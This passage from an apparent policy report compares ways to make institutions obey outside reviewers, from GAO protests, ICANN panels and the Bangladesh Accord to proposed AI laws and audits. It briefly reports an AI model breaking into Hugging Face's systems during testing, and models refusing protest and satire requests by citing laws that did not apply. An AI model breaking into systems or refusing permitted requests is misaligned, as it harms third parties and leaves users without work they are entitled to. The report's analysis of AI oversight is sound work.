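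GAO upheld the protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force either evaluate the bids again or change its requirements and start over. The Air Force did not dispute the finding, but it refused the main remedy because it would have to pay iGov for ending the contract, and then either buy a more expensive product with fewer of the features it wanted or accept a long delay. It agreed to pay ATP's costs of protesting, but withdrew an earlier offer to cover what ATP had spent on its proposal. GAO asked Congress to make the Air Force pay that money, but did not ask Congress to reopen the award. By then iGov had been working on the order for months.

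One case cannot prove that the hold would have changed the result. The Air Force might have overridden it, or refused because of the price alone. But the case fits Downs and colleagues' argument that compliance depends on what a ruling demands. Evaluating bids again is a nuisance for an agency, but the agency often has little stake in which company wins. GAO's regulations also require it to consider cost, urgency and the agency's mission before it recommends anything, so it never recommends some of the hardest remedies.

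### Safety recommendations after accidents

The NTSB works without an automatic hold, and many of its recommendations involve more than repeating an evaluation. It cannot order a railway to install equipment or an airline to change its training. It has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own assessment recipients have acted acceptably on roughly four in five.

When the Board addresses a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law send a formal written reply within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give a timetable for anything it will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. The Board publishes the correspondence, judges whether each response is acceptable and can keep a recommendation open for years. It also has legal powers to obtain evidence,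 so it doesn't have to rely on a company's goodwill for access.

Private companies have no comparable duty to reply. In 2017, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, the Board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers' attention better. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the Board's chairman complained that Tesla had not done so after 881 days.

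Expensive recommendations can take much longer to be adopted. The Board began calling for automatic train control after two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Railways resisted the cost, and regulators did not require a nationwide system. In 2008 a commuter train hit a freight train in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people, and Congress then required the technology on many main lines. Railways finished installing it in 2020, at a cost of more than $10 billion. The Board's persistence gave Congress a solution it could adopt, but getting the equipment installed took a law. The Board counted more than 150 accidents over those decades that the system could have prevented.

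### The women's pensions report

The British pensions ombudsman had strong legal powers to obtain evidence and could take its findings directly to Parliament. When it published its report in March 2024, it doubted that the Department for Work and Pensions would provide a remedy, so it took the unusual step of asking Parliament to intervene. The government refused to pay in December 2024.

Campaigners challenged the refusal in court. In November 2025, shortly before the hearing, the government agreed to reconsider because an old departmental study of pension forecasts had come to light. Early in 2026 it refused again. The lawsuit had made ministers revisit their decision, but English courts generally ask whether a minister had rational grounds for rejecting an ombudsman's recommendation, not whether the ombudsman's remedy was better.

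Departments normally follow the ombudsman's recommendations, but most of those cost them little, and this compensation could have cost up to £10.5 billion. The government also had no pending action to put on hold, because the letters had gone out late many years before. A British minister has less to fear from Parliament than an American agency has from Congress. The government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so the ombudsman was in effect asking the government's own MPs to overrule it.

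Costly recommendations do sometimes succeed, at least in part. In 2008 the ombudsman found that regulators had failed policyholders of Equitable Life, an insurer that had nearly collapsed, and called for a compensation scheme. The government rejected several of the findings, but the High Court ruled that some of its reasons for doing so were inadequate. That ruling helped the policyholders, and after the 2010 election a new government set aside about £1.5 billion for them, roughly a third of their estimated losses of more than £4 billion.

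### Ethics boards at Axon and Google

Technology companies have tried advisory boards with none of these supports. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The following year the board published a report advising against facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. This was a success for published advice, although the technology was not yet reliable enough to be very valuable to Axon. The restraint lasted about six years, until police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list in December 2025.

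The board had less influence over a project that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, cared about. In spring 2022 its members voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Smith then announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a use the board had not had time to review. After a public outcry Axon paused the project, but nine board members resigned.

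Publicity did help bring about Axon's pause. Smith's announcement was alarming and easy to understand, and the members' expertise and reputations made their objections newsworthy. Pausing was also easy for Axon because it had no finished product to withdraw and no customers to compensate. The members could use this pressure only once, since resigning ended their access to the company.

Google announced an eight-member external AI council in March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met or given any advice. Whether or not the employees' complaint had merit, the council existed only as long as Google chose to keep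 it.

### What the successful reviewers had behind them

Neither Google nor Axon had a legal duty to give its board evidence, respond to its advice or keep it running. GAO and the NTSB, by contrast, have permanent legal mandates and can use the law to get evidence. Their recommendations often prompt a formal reply, and Congress may take an interest in a refusal. In GAO cases, agencies also face the interim hold and the court. Because these pressures operate together, GAO's compliance rate doesn't show how much each contributes, or how often agencies would follow its rulings if publicity were the only pressure.

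The pensions ombudsman failed despite having a legal mandate and good evidence. A duty to give reasons probably works best when the reasons for refusing are embarrassing. It is much less effective when an institution can openly say that the remedy costs too much, as the British government and the Air Force both did. In such cases, the reviewer needs help from someone the institution does not control, and the outside auditors under the White House Accord have no such help.

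Published findings may therefore be enough to get a developer to correct a fault that is cheap to fix, especially if it must reply by a deadline and the public can easily understand the fault. They are much less likely to make it postpone a flagship model or compensate thousands of people. An interim hold on the model's release would give the developer a reason to settle the reviewer's concerns quickly, but it would not help people the developer had already harmed.

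## The case for rulings a company agrees in advance to obey

A developer could supply the missing pressure itself by promising, before any dispute arises, to obey an outside body's rulings. If it put the promise in a contract, a trust or its own charter, somebody could sue it for breaking the promise.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board have been among the most persistent advocates of this idea for AI. The Board hears appeals about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta must carry out its rulings on individual posts. *Tying Tech to the Mast*, by Board member Nossel (2026), uses an image from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

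The argument assumes that a company will want different things at different times. A year before a release, its directors can sincerely agree that an outside body should be able to hold back a dangerous model. In the week of the release, with a competitor about to launch something similar, the same directors may find reasons to think the danger is small. Fair terms are also easier to accept in advance than during a dispute, because the directors don't yet know which of their decisions the body will overturn. Customers and governments can also rely more on a promise that the company cannot take back.

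Advocates also expect law to arrive too late. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who both sit on the Board, agree with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that legislation is essential but slow. They do not expect this to improve, because companies have moved on to new technology by the time legislators have responded to the old.

OpenAI's safety committee is some evidence that a company will tolerate a body that can stop it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had earlier been silent about its use of that power, but he testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. The committee's requests for more information also delayed other models, and Kolter said the company had not pushed back. But the public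 does not know when or why the committee stepped in, and the delays may have done OpenAI little harm. The committee also belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it is less of an outsider than the kind of body the Oversight Board's members have in mind.

### What Oversight Board members ask for

Yoshino and Lemos want a body that makes specific decisions and publishes its reasons. Some decisions would bind the company and the rest would be recommendations, but the company would have to respond publicly to all of them. The body would need a defined remit that could adapt as the company's problems changed, and a duty to act within it.

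Most of their other conditions aim to stop a company from punishing overseers who rule against it. The body's funding should be irrevocable. The body should control its own membership and be able to remove members only for cause. Members should come from many parts of the world and serve fixed terms that end at different times, so that the company could not replace them all at once.

They also want the body to judge the company by standards it cannot change when they become inconvenient, such as commitments it has already published or international human rights law, which the Oversight Board applies to Meta. The "constitution" Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models could be one such standard. Nossel complained in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* (January 2026) that it was "about vibes, not rights". Yoshino and Lemos cite her objection that it has no enforcement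 mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. They criticise the Long-Term Benefit Trust for its secrecy, its trustees' one-year terms and the stockholders' power to override it.

Evaluators have asked for some of the same protections. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each developer to bring in several organisations and let them disclose where they disagree. These conditions would make a finding more trustworthy, but Yoshino and Lemos also want the company to obey some findings.

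Yoshino and Lemos leave open which decisions an AI developer should have to obey. Meta's case is simple, because the Oversight Board tells it to leave a post up or take it down. An order to reopen a wrongly suspended ChatGPT account would be similarly simple. An order to hold back a new model would cost far more and require different expertise. Yoshino and Lemos write that AI's "architectural decisions" demand at least as much accountability as Meta's decisions about content, but do not say whether outsiders should be able to block such a decision.

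The Board is also looking for work in the industry it is advising. Carozza and Nossel (2025) appealed to AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*. In *What We’re Working on Next*, the Board's plans for the following year, Carozza (2026) promised to engage with more companies and press for safeguards in the design of language models. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to "those of you building AI", appeared on 1 October, two days after the White House Accord.

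Meta's Oversight Board has also tried to show what it could do by testing ten models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It asked them for protest materials and satire aimed at various governments. The models were more likely to advise users not to protest against governments that restrict speech. They often cited those governments' laws when refusing, although the Board had sent its requests from Australia, where the laws do not apply. The developers had no duty to respond, and no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Some AI companies had privately signalled that they were open to it, but Meta had so far declined to let the Board go ahead, according to AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, which summarises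 another Engadget report.

The Board's members have a stake in the model they recommend, because work for other companies would give the Board income from outside Meta. They have also spent years giving orders to a powerful company, which few others advising AI developers have done. Two older arrangements, in internet governance and the clothing industry, make it possible to test their advice without relying on the Board's account of itself.

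### ICANN's review panels

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system. It decides which endings, such as .com or .africa, can exist in web addresses and who may run them. Under its Independent Review Process, a person or company harmed by an ICANN decision can ask a panel of arbitrators to rule that ICANN broke its own articles of incorporation or bylaws.

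ICM Registry, a company that wanted to run the .xxx domain for pornography sites, won the first ruling. ICANN's board had voted in 2005 to negotiate a contract with ICM, but rejected its application in 2007 after several governments objected. In February 2010 the panel found, by two votes to one, that the board had already accepted that ICM met the criteria and had not acted fairly when it reopened the question.

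The panel also held that its ruling was only advisory. ICANN's bylaws allowed the panel to "declare" that the board had broken the rules and to "recommend" a pause, but required the board only to "consider" the result. ICANN approved .xxx anyway in March 2011, despite continuing opposition from governments.

Later panels disagreed about whether they could bind ICANN. In 2014, arbitrators in a dispute over .africa decided that they could, partly because ICANN made every applicant give up the right to sue, so an applicant would have no real remedy if the panel could only advise. The following year, a panel hearing a complaint from the printing company Vistaprint returned to the view that its rulings were advisory.

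DotConnectAfrica, which had brought the .africa case, won in 2015 but never got the domain. ICANN resumed its review of the company's application, then rejected it because too few African governments supported it. DotConnectAfrica sued, but the Californian courts would not hear its claims because it had told the panel that applicants could not go to court, and had won a favourable ruling partly on that basis.

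ICANN made the rulings binding when it needed other people's agreement. The US government had long overseen part of ICANN's work under a contract, and in 2014 it announced that it would hand this role to the wider internet community. Many of the businesses, engineers and campaigners in that community wanted stronger ways to hold ICANN to account before the handover. Under the bylaws that took effect on 1 October 2016, a panel's decision is final and binding, and ICANN's board must state publicly whether it will comply. If the board refuses, the complainant can ask a court to enforce the decision without rehearing the whole dispute.

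The new bylaws also made it difficult for ICANN to change the review process. An amendment needs the votes of three-quarters of the directors and the approval of a separate body that represents internet businesses, users, governments and others. But the panels' powers over remedies remained narrow. They can declare that ICANN broke its rules, but they can still only recommend an interim hold, and the board usually gets to make the disputed decision again.

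A dispute over .web showed how much this matters. In 2016 Nu Dotco won an auction for the domain with a $135 million bid. Verisign, which runs .com, had secretly supplied the money in return for a promise that it would eventually get .web. Afilias, the runner-up, argued that the arrangement broke the auction rules and asked the panel to award it the domain.

In May 2021 the panel ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws by moving towards a contract with Nu Dotco without first deciding whether Afilias was right. It declined to settle that question itself and recommended that ICANN keep .web on hold until the board had done so. Almost two years later, the board decided that Nu Dotco had not broken the rules. Afilias's successor, Altanovo, then began a second case, which was still pending in early 2025.

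ICANN could therefore obey the ruling and still reach the result Afilias had opposed. Its board may have been right about the auction, but Afilias had not got an outside decision on the issue it cared about most. The long hold also harmed Nu Dotco and Verisign, which could not use what they had paid for. GAO's holds on federal contracts do less damage because GAO must decide within 100 days, while ICANN's panels have no comparable deadline.

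Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, won a ruling against ICANN in December 2022 over the removal of limits on the wholesale prices of .org and .info. The panel found that ICANN had made the change without the openness its bylaws required. It recommended remedies, including a study of whether price controls were needed, but did not restore the limits. In 2024 Namecheap went to court in California to try to make ICANN comply.

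ICM did better with an advisory ruling than Afilias did with a binding one. ICM's panel found that the board had already accepted the company's application on the disputed point, which left the board few respectable reasons to refuse it again. Afilias's panel sent the question back to the board to decide. A developer that promised to obey an outside body could keep just as much control if the body could only tell it to reconsider.

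### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but factory managers ordered people back to work. Auditors applying a European retailers' code of conduct had visited two of the factories in the building but had not checked whether it was structurally sound. A few months earlier, more than 250 workers had died in a fire at Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that had received a respected social-responsibility certificate weeks before the fire.

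These audits were voluntary, and the results usually went to the factory or its customers, not to the workers. A factory owner had little reason to reveal an expensive fault to a brand that might take its orders elsewhere, and a brand that learned of one had no duty to help pay for repairs.

Unions had proposed a binding alternative at a meeting in Dhaka in 2011, where a Walmart representative objected to the cost. The American clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo signed a version of it in 2012, but it needed four signatories to take effect, and no others had joined by the time Rana Plaza collapsed. Within a month of the collapse, dozens of brands had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with the international union federations IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories and two million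 workers.

Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings and a timetable for repairs. Each brand had to require its suppliers to make the repairs, and to negotiate prices or other terms that made them affordable. If a supplier refused, every brand in the agreement had to stop buying from it. The brands paid for the inspections, up to $500,000 a year each. Workers gained the right to refuse dangerous work without losing pay.

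A dispute went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. Either side could then take it to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award. The unions could therefore bring a claim in Europe or the United States without relying on the Bangladeshi courts.

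IndustriALL and UNI used the clause in 2016 against two global brands. The unions accused the brands of failing to make suppliers complete repairs on time and failing to ensure that the suppliers could afford them. The Accord specified little about how an arbitration should work, so the parties spent months arguing about procedure. The brands also argued that the unions had brought the claims too early, because the committee had not reached a decision. In September 2017 the tribunal, which worked under the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, allowed the claims to proceed but kept the brands' names secret.

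Both brands settled before the tribunal could rule on whether they had broken the agreement. The first settled in December 2017 on confidential terms. The second agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers. These were unusually direct remedies for workers at a company's suppliers. But the unions needed both the staff to pursue a case for more than a year and an American law firm that represented them for free.

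When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had repaired about 85% of the hazards that engineers found in the initial inspections, and the share later rose above 90%. Most factories missed their original deadlines, and installing fire alarms and sprinklers and strengthening buildings took longest. Even so, factories fixed many dangers that years of voluntary audits had left in place.

The arbitration clause does not deserve all the credit. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to join the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in which unions had no power to take a brand to arbitration. By the end of 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Like the Accord, it used qualified engineers, published its results and cut off suppliers that refused to cooperate. The Alliance had the Accord's standard to match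 and covered fewer factories, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of binding the brands, but it suggests that competent inspections and the threat of losing customers brought about much of the repair work.

The Accord was also designed to prevent future disasters. Compensation for the Rana Plaza victims and their families came from a separate fund that relied on voluntary donations and did not raise the $30 million it needed until June 2015.

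### Narrow terms and early exits

Critics object that a company chooses what it will be bound by. It can accept rulings on small matters, keep the expensive decisions for itself, and withdraw when the arrangement becomes inconvenient. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems and dozens of technology companies announced a new safety alliance, Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* rejected the idea that such voluntary initiatives could replace government. An essay in Just Security questions reliance on either companies or states, and proposes a "third way" in which oversight boards, campaign groups, academic laboratories and councils of users would scrutinise developers. That would produce more findings, but developers would still need a reason to obey them.

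The best protection against narrow terms is to let outsiders help write them. The unions negotiated the Accord with the brands, which is why it dealt with the awkward question of who would pay for repairs. Meta, by contrast, designed its Oversight Board itself and decided which of the board's rulings would be binding. An AI developer could negotiate with organisations that represent its users, the owners of systems its models might damage, or large customers. Each would need the right to bring a claim, because a promise is hard to enforce if only the company that made it can enforce it.

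An agreement can also make leaving difficult. ICANN's directors cannot repeal its review process alone, and brands that signed the Accord were committed for five years. A developer could likewise sign for a fixed period and agree that leaving would not end cases already under way. Irrevocable funding is a weaker safeguard because it protects only money the company has already handed over. In May 2026, Meta put enough into the Oversight Board's irrevocable trust to keep the board running through 2028, according to Tolomia (2026). Meta can still decline to provide any more.

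The Accord's successors show that an agreement can outlast its first term, though not always in the same form. About 200 brands signed a second agreement that took effect in 2018. Bangladeshi factory owners and the government wanted the inspections under local control, and a court case threatened to close the Accord's office in Dhaka. In 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, a new national body in which factory owners share power with brands and unions, took over the inspections. The brands' promises remained enforceable under the International Accord of 2021, which expanded to Pakistan in 2023. Later that year brands and unions renewed it for three years, after which it renews automatically for three more.

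Competition makes it harder for a company to bind itself alone. A brand that paid for sprinklers while its rivals did not would have had higher costs, and a developer that accepted outside delays might lose customers to one that didn't. The Accord reduced this problem because more than 200 competitors took on the same duties. The six companies that signed the White House Accord could do something similar by letting its outside auditors require repairs and an arbitrator settle disputes. However, competition law might limit how far they could jointly agree to delay products.

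AI developers may not want to agree to binding rulings. PVH and Tchibo could not find two more brands to join them before Rana Plaza, and ICANN gave its panels binding power when it wanted to end American oversight. Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to act "before, not after, a catastrophe occurs", but the main precedents, including the Oversight Board, arose under outside pressure. The break-ins of 2026 put some pressure on AI developers, who responded with an agreement that nobody can enforce. Even a much stronger contract would not bind a developer that refused to sign, as Walmart and Gap did in 2013.

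## The case for rulings backed by public law

A statute applies to a company whether or not it consents, unlike the agreement that Walmart and Gap declined to sign. A statute also eases the problem of competition, because every developer above the threshold has to accept the same delays and pay for the same tests.

The state has other advantages over a reviewer who works under contract. A regulator can demand documents that a company would rather withhold, and a court can seize the property of a company that ignores a fine. A legislature can also give harmed people standing, the right to bring a case, even if they have no contract with the developer, as with the owner of a server that a model broke into during testing.

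In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They asked for government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. Senator Adam Schiff welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could make every company accept them.

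Legislators do not always use these powers. US state laws on frontier AI mainly require developers to publish their plans and report accidents. Of the measures below, only the EU's AI Act expressly allows officials to take a general-purpose model off the market.

| Measure | Who can make a finding | Who can order a change | Largest penalty | Can an affected person start a case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
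| California's SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Nobody expressly | $1 million per violation | Only a whistleblower |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Nobody expressly | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but some can complain |
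| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal reviewers, if the developer takes part | Terms confidential | Terms confidential, but taking part is voluntary | No |
| US consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission or a court | The Federal Trade Commission or a court | Usually none for a first violation, then over $50,000 for each breach of an order | No, but anyone can complain |

### State laws

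California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

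The law makes a company's own safety promises enforceable. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and an outside evaluator reports that the developer skipped the test. The attorney general could use that report in court. If the evaluator concluded that the framework was too weak, the attorney general would have no case, because the company decides what goes into it. The company can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

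People harmed by a model cannot sue under SB 53, but they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Employees can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill in 2025 that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the penalties by 90 percent, and brought the bill close to SB 53. The law will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and will allow a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write rules.

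Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sees signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such laws make outside findings more useful, but companies still choose most of their own remedies.

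### The European Commission's powers

Developers have had to follow the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not show whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a serious danger that could spread across the EU. It may then tell the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these instructions requests, but the Commission can fine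 a developer that refuses.

If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The Mundra fishing families had no such protection when the IFC promised studies and remedial measures.

Outsiders can prompt the Commission to act but cannot force it to. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation. A business that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the developer has broken the rules. Members of the public can complain to national authorities, but they have no right under the Act to compensation or to an order against the developer.

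These powers are only four months old, so there is little record to judge them by. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of them, partly because it does not have to announce a request for information.

### Federal review and the Federal Trade Commission

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary federal review whose detailed terms remain secret. The government gets up to 30 days to examine a model's national security risks before its release, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order*. The director of the National Security Agency leads the selection of models. The White House described the process as a way to share "cutting-edge cyber models" and denied that it was overseeing all new models.

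A voluntary review can still influence a release. Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July only after the federal government signed off, as Gadinis (2026) notes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. A company that wants government contracts may treat an official's concerns as an order. But an informal order is hard to challenge in court, because the developer may have no written decision to contest. The public also cannot tell whether the reviewers missed a danger or found one and let the release go ahead.

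The White House is also pressing developers to hire outside safety auditors. Its AI task force, the SI Force, has set them a deadline of 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer that meets the deadline may still reject its auditor's recommendations.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel evidence under a much older law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).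 People at other AI companies received similar demands.

If the FTC establishes a violation, it can order a company to change its practices, and it has sometimes made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data. These powers give it a way to act on a private reviewer's finding. For example, a company that advertises the outside audits it promised in the White House Accord and then obstructs them may have deceived its customers. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to matter to those customers, which is easier for a promise about users' privacy than for one about the controls on an unreleased model.

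### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly over who would test the models and what standard the models would have to meet.

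Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would have private verification organisations assess models but would set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The Foundation for American Innovation praised that version. Obernolte has not put his name to the revision.

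Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on private verification organisations to test it. Under a licence requirement, the developer cannot profit from delay, because it cannot sell the model until the reviewer is satisfied. GAO's automatic hold puts similar pressure on federal agencies.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test a model both before the developer used it internally and before release, which might have caught some of the danger behind the 2026 break-ins. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. The Office of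 Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have a clearer claim for its losses, even if no regulator acted.

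### From an auditor's finding to a public order

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the discussion draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act, shows how a private auditor might bring about public enforcement and where the attempt could fail. It would require a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department.

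The auditor would be entitled to access unredacted records, staff and systems. Every six months it would report to CAISI on whether the developer had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Within 30 days the developer would have to say what it had done, or intended to do, about the auditor's recommendations. The auditor would attach a signed opinion on whether that was adequate. Within another two weeks the developer would tell the auditor what corrective action, "if any", it had taken.

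A developer could apparently adopt none of the recommended fixes without paying a penalty. The draft sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, refusing access, filing no response, keeping no records or misleading CAISI, but not for rejecting a recommended fix. CAISI could order another audit to check whether the developer had made the correction, but that audit would produce another report.

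If the auditor instead found that the developer had broken its own framework, the US attorney general could ask a court for penalties and an injunction ordering it to comply, because another section of the draft would make the framework legally binding. State attorneys general who had joined the scheme could do the same. The developer would therefore be safest if it wrote a modest framework and followed it exactly. The Commerce Department could limit this by writing rules on how developers must assess and manage risk, but its power to do so would expire after three years.

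The audits would cover only catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A user defamed by a chatbot would have to seek a remedy elsewhere. Members of the public could report a safety incident to CAISI, but CAISI would not have to review their reports. Whistleblowers, however, could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

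The MONITOR Act would tie findings to orders more closely, because the government could refuse to approve a model that failed its outside assessment. METR's work at Anthropic and the audits under the White House Accord have no such link. The resulting reports may give the FTC or a state attorney general useful evidence, but either would have to open a separate case and prove a violation of some other law.

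### Political control, secrecy and delay

An official with the power to block dangerous models could also use it for political reasons. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the June order gave the NSA's director enough discretion to "weaponize" reviews against companies in conflict with the government. His example was Anthropic, which was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. The risk grew later that month, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The case arose from Trump's dismissal of a commissioner at the FTC, the agency that is questioning Anthropic and OpenAI.

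Legislators can limit this power by requiring published criteria, written reasons, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a court. They can also let several officials enforce the same rules, so that a president's allies cannot protect a favoured company by doing nothing. The draft Great American AI Act partly does this by letting state attorneys general sue. But a state's case would have to wait if the federal attorney general brought a case over the same violations, so an administration could stall a strong state case by bringing a weak one of its own.

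State laws are more valuable if the federal regulator is unreliable, so it matters whether Congress overrides them. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, which could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed that provision. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but in return it would have created a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

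Companies can influence a statute before it binds them, much as they can negotiate narrow terms in a contract. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. But legislatures debate and amend bills in public, and members can vote against a weak one.

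Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. In its September letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that a framework shared only with the largest developers could favour them over smaller and open-source competitors. The signatories, who ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, accepted that the government might need to withhold some details. A report that explains how a model could help someone build a weapon should stay secret, but the government could publish the test's standards, its deadline and the decision. The June draft would have exempted audit reports from freedom of information requests and let CAISI publish only periodic summaries.

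Public law is also slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Its emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, which is a sensible way to handle the delay because an official can stop a release before detailed standards are written.

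A regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that mandatory evaluation binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with their releases. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, plus fees from developers and auditors.

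### Standards without an agency

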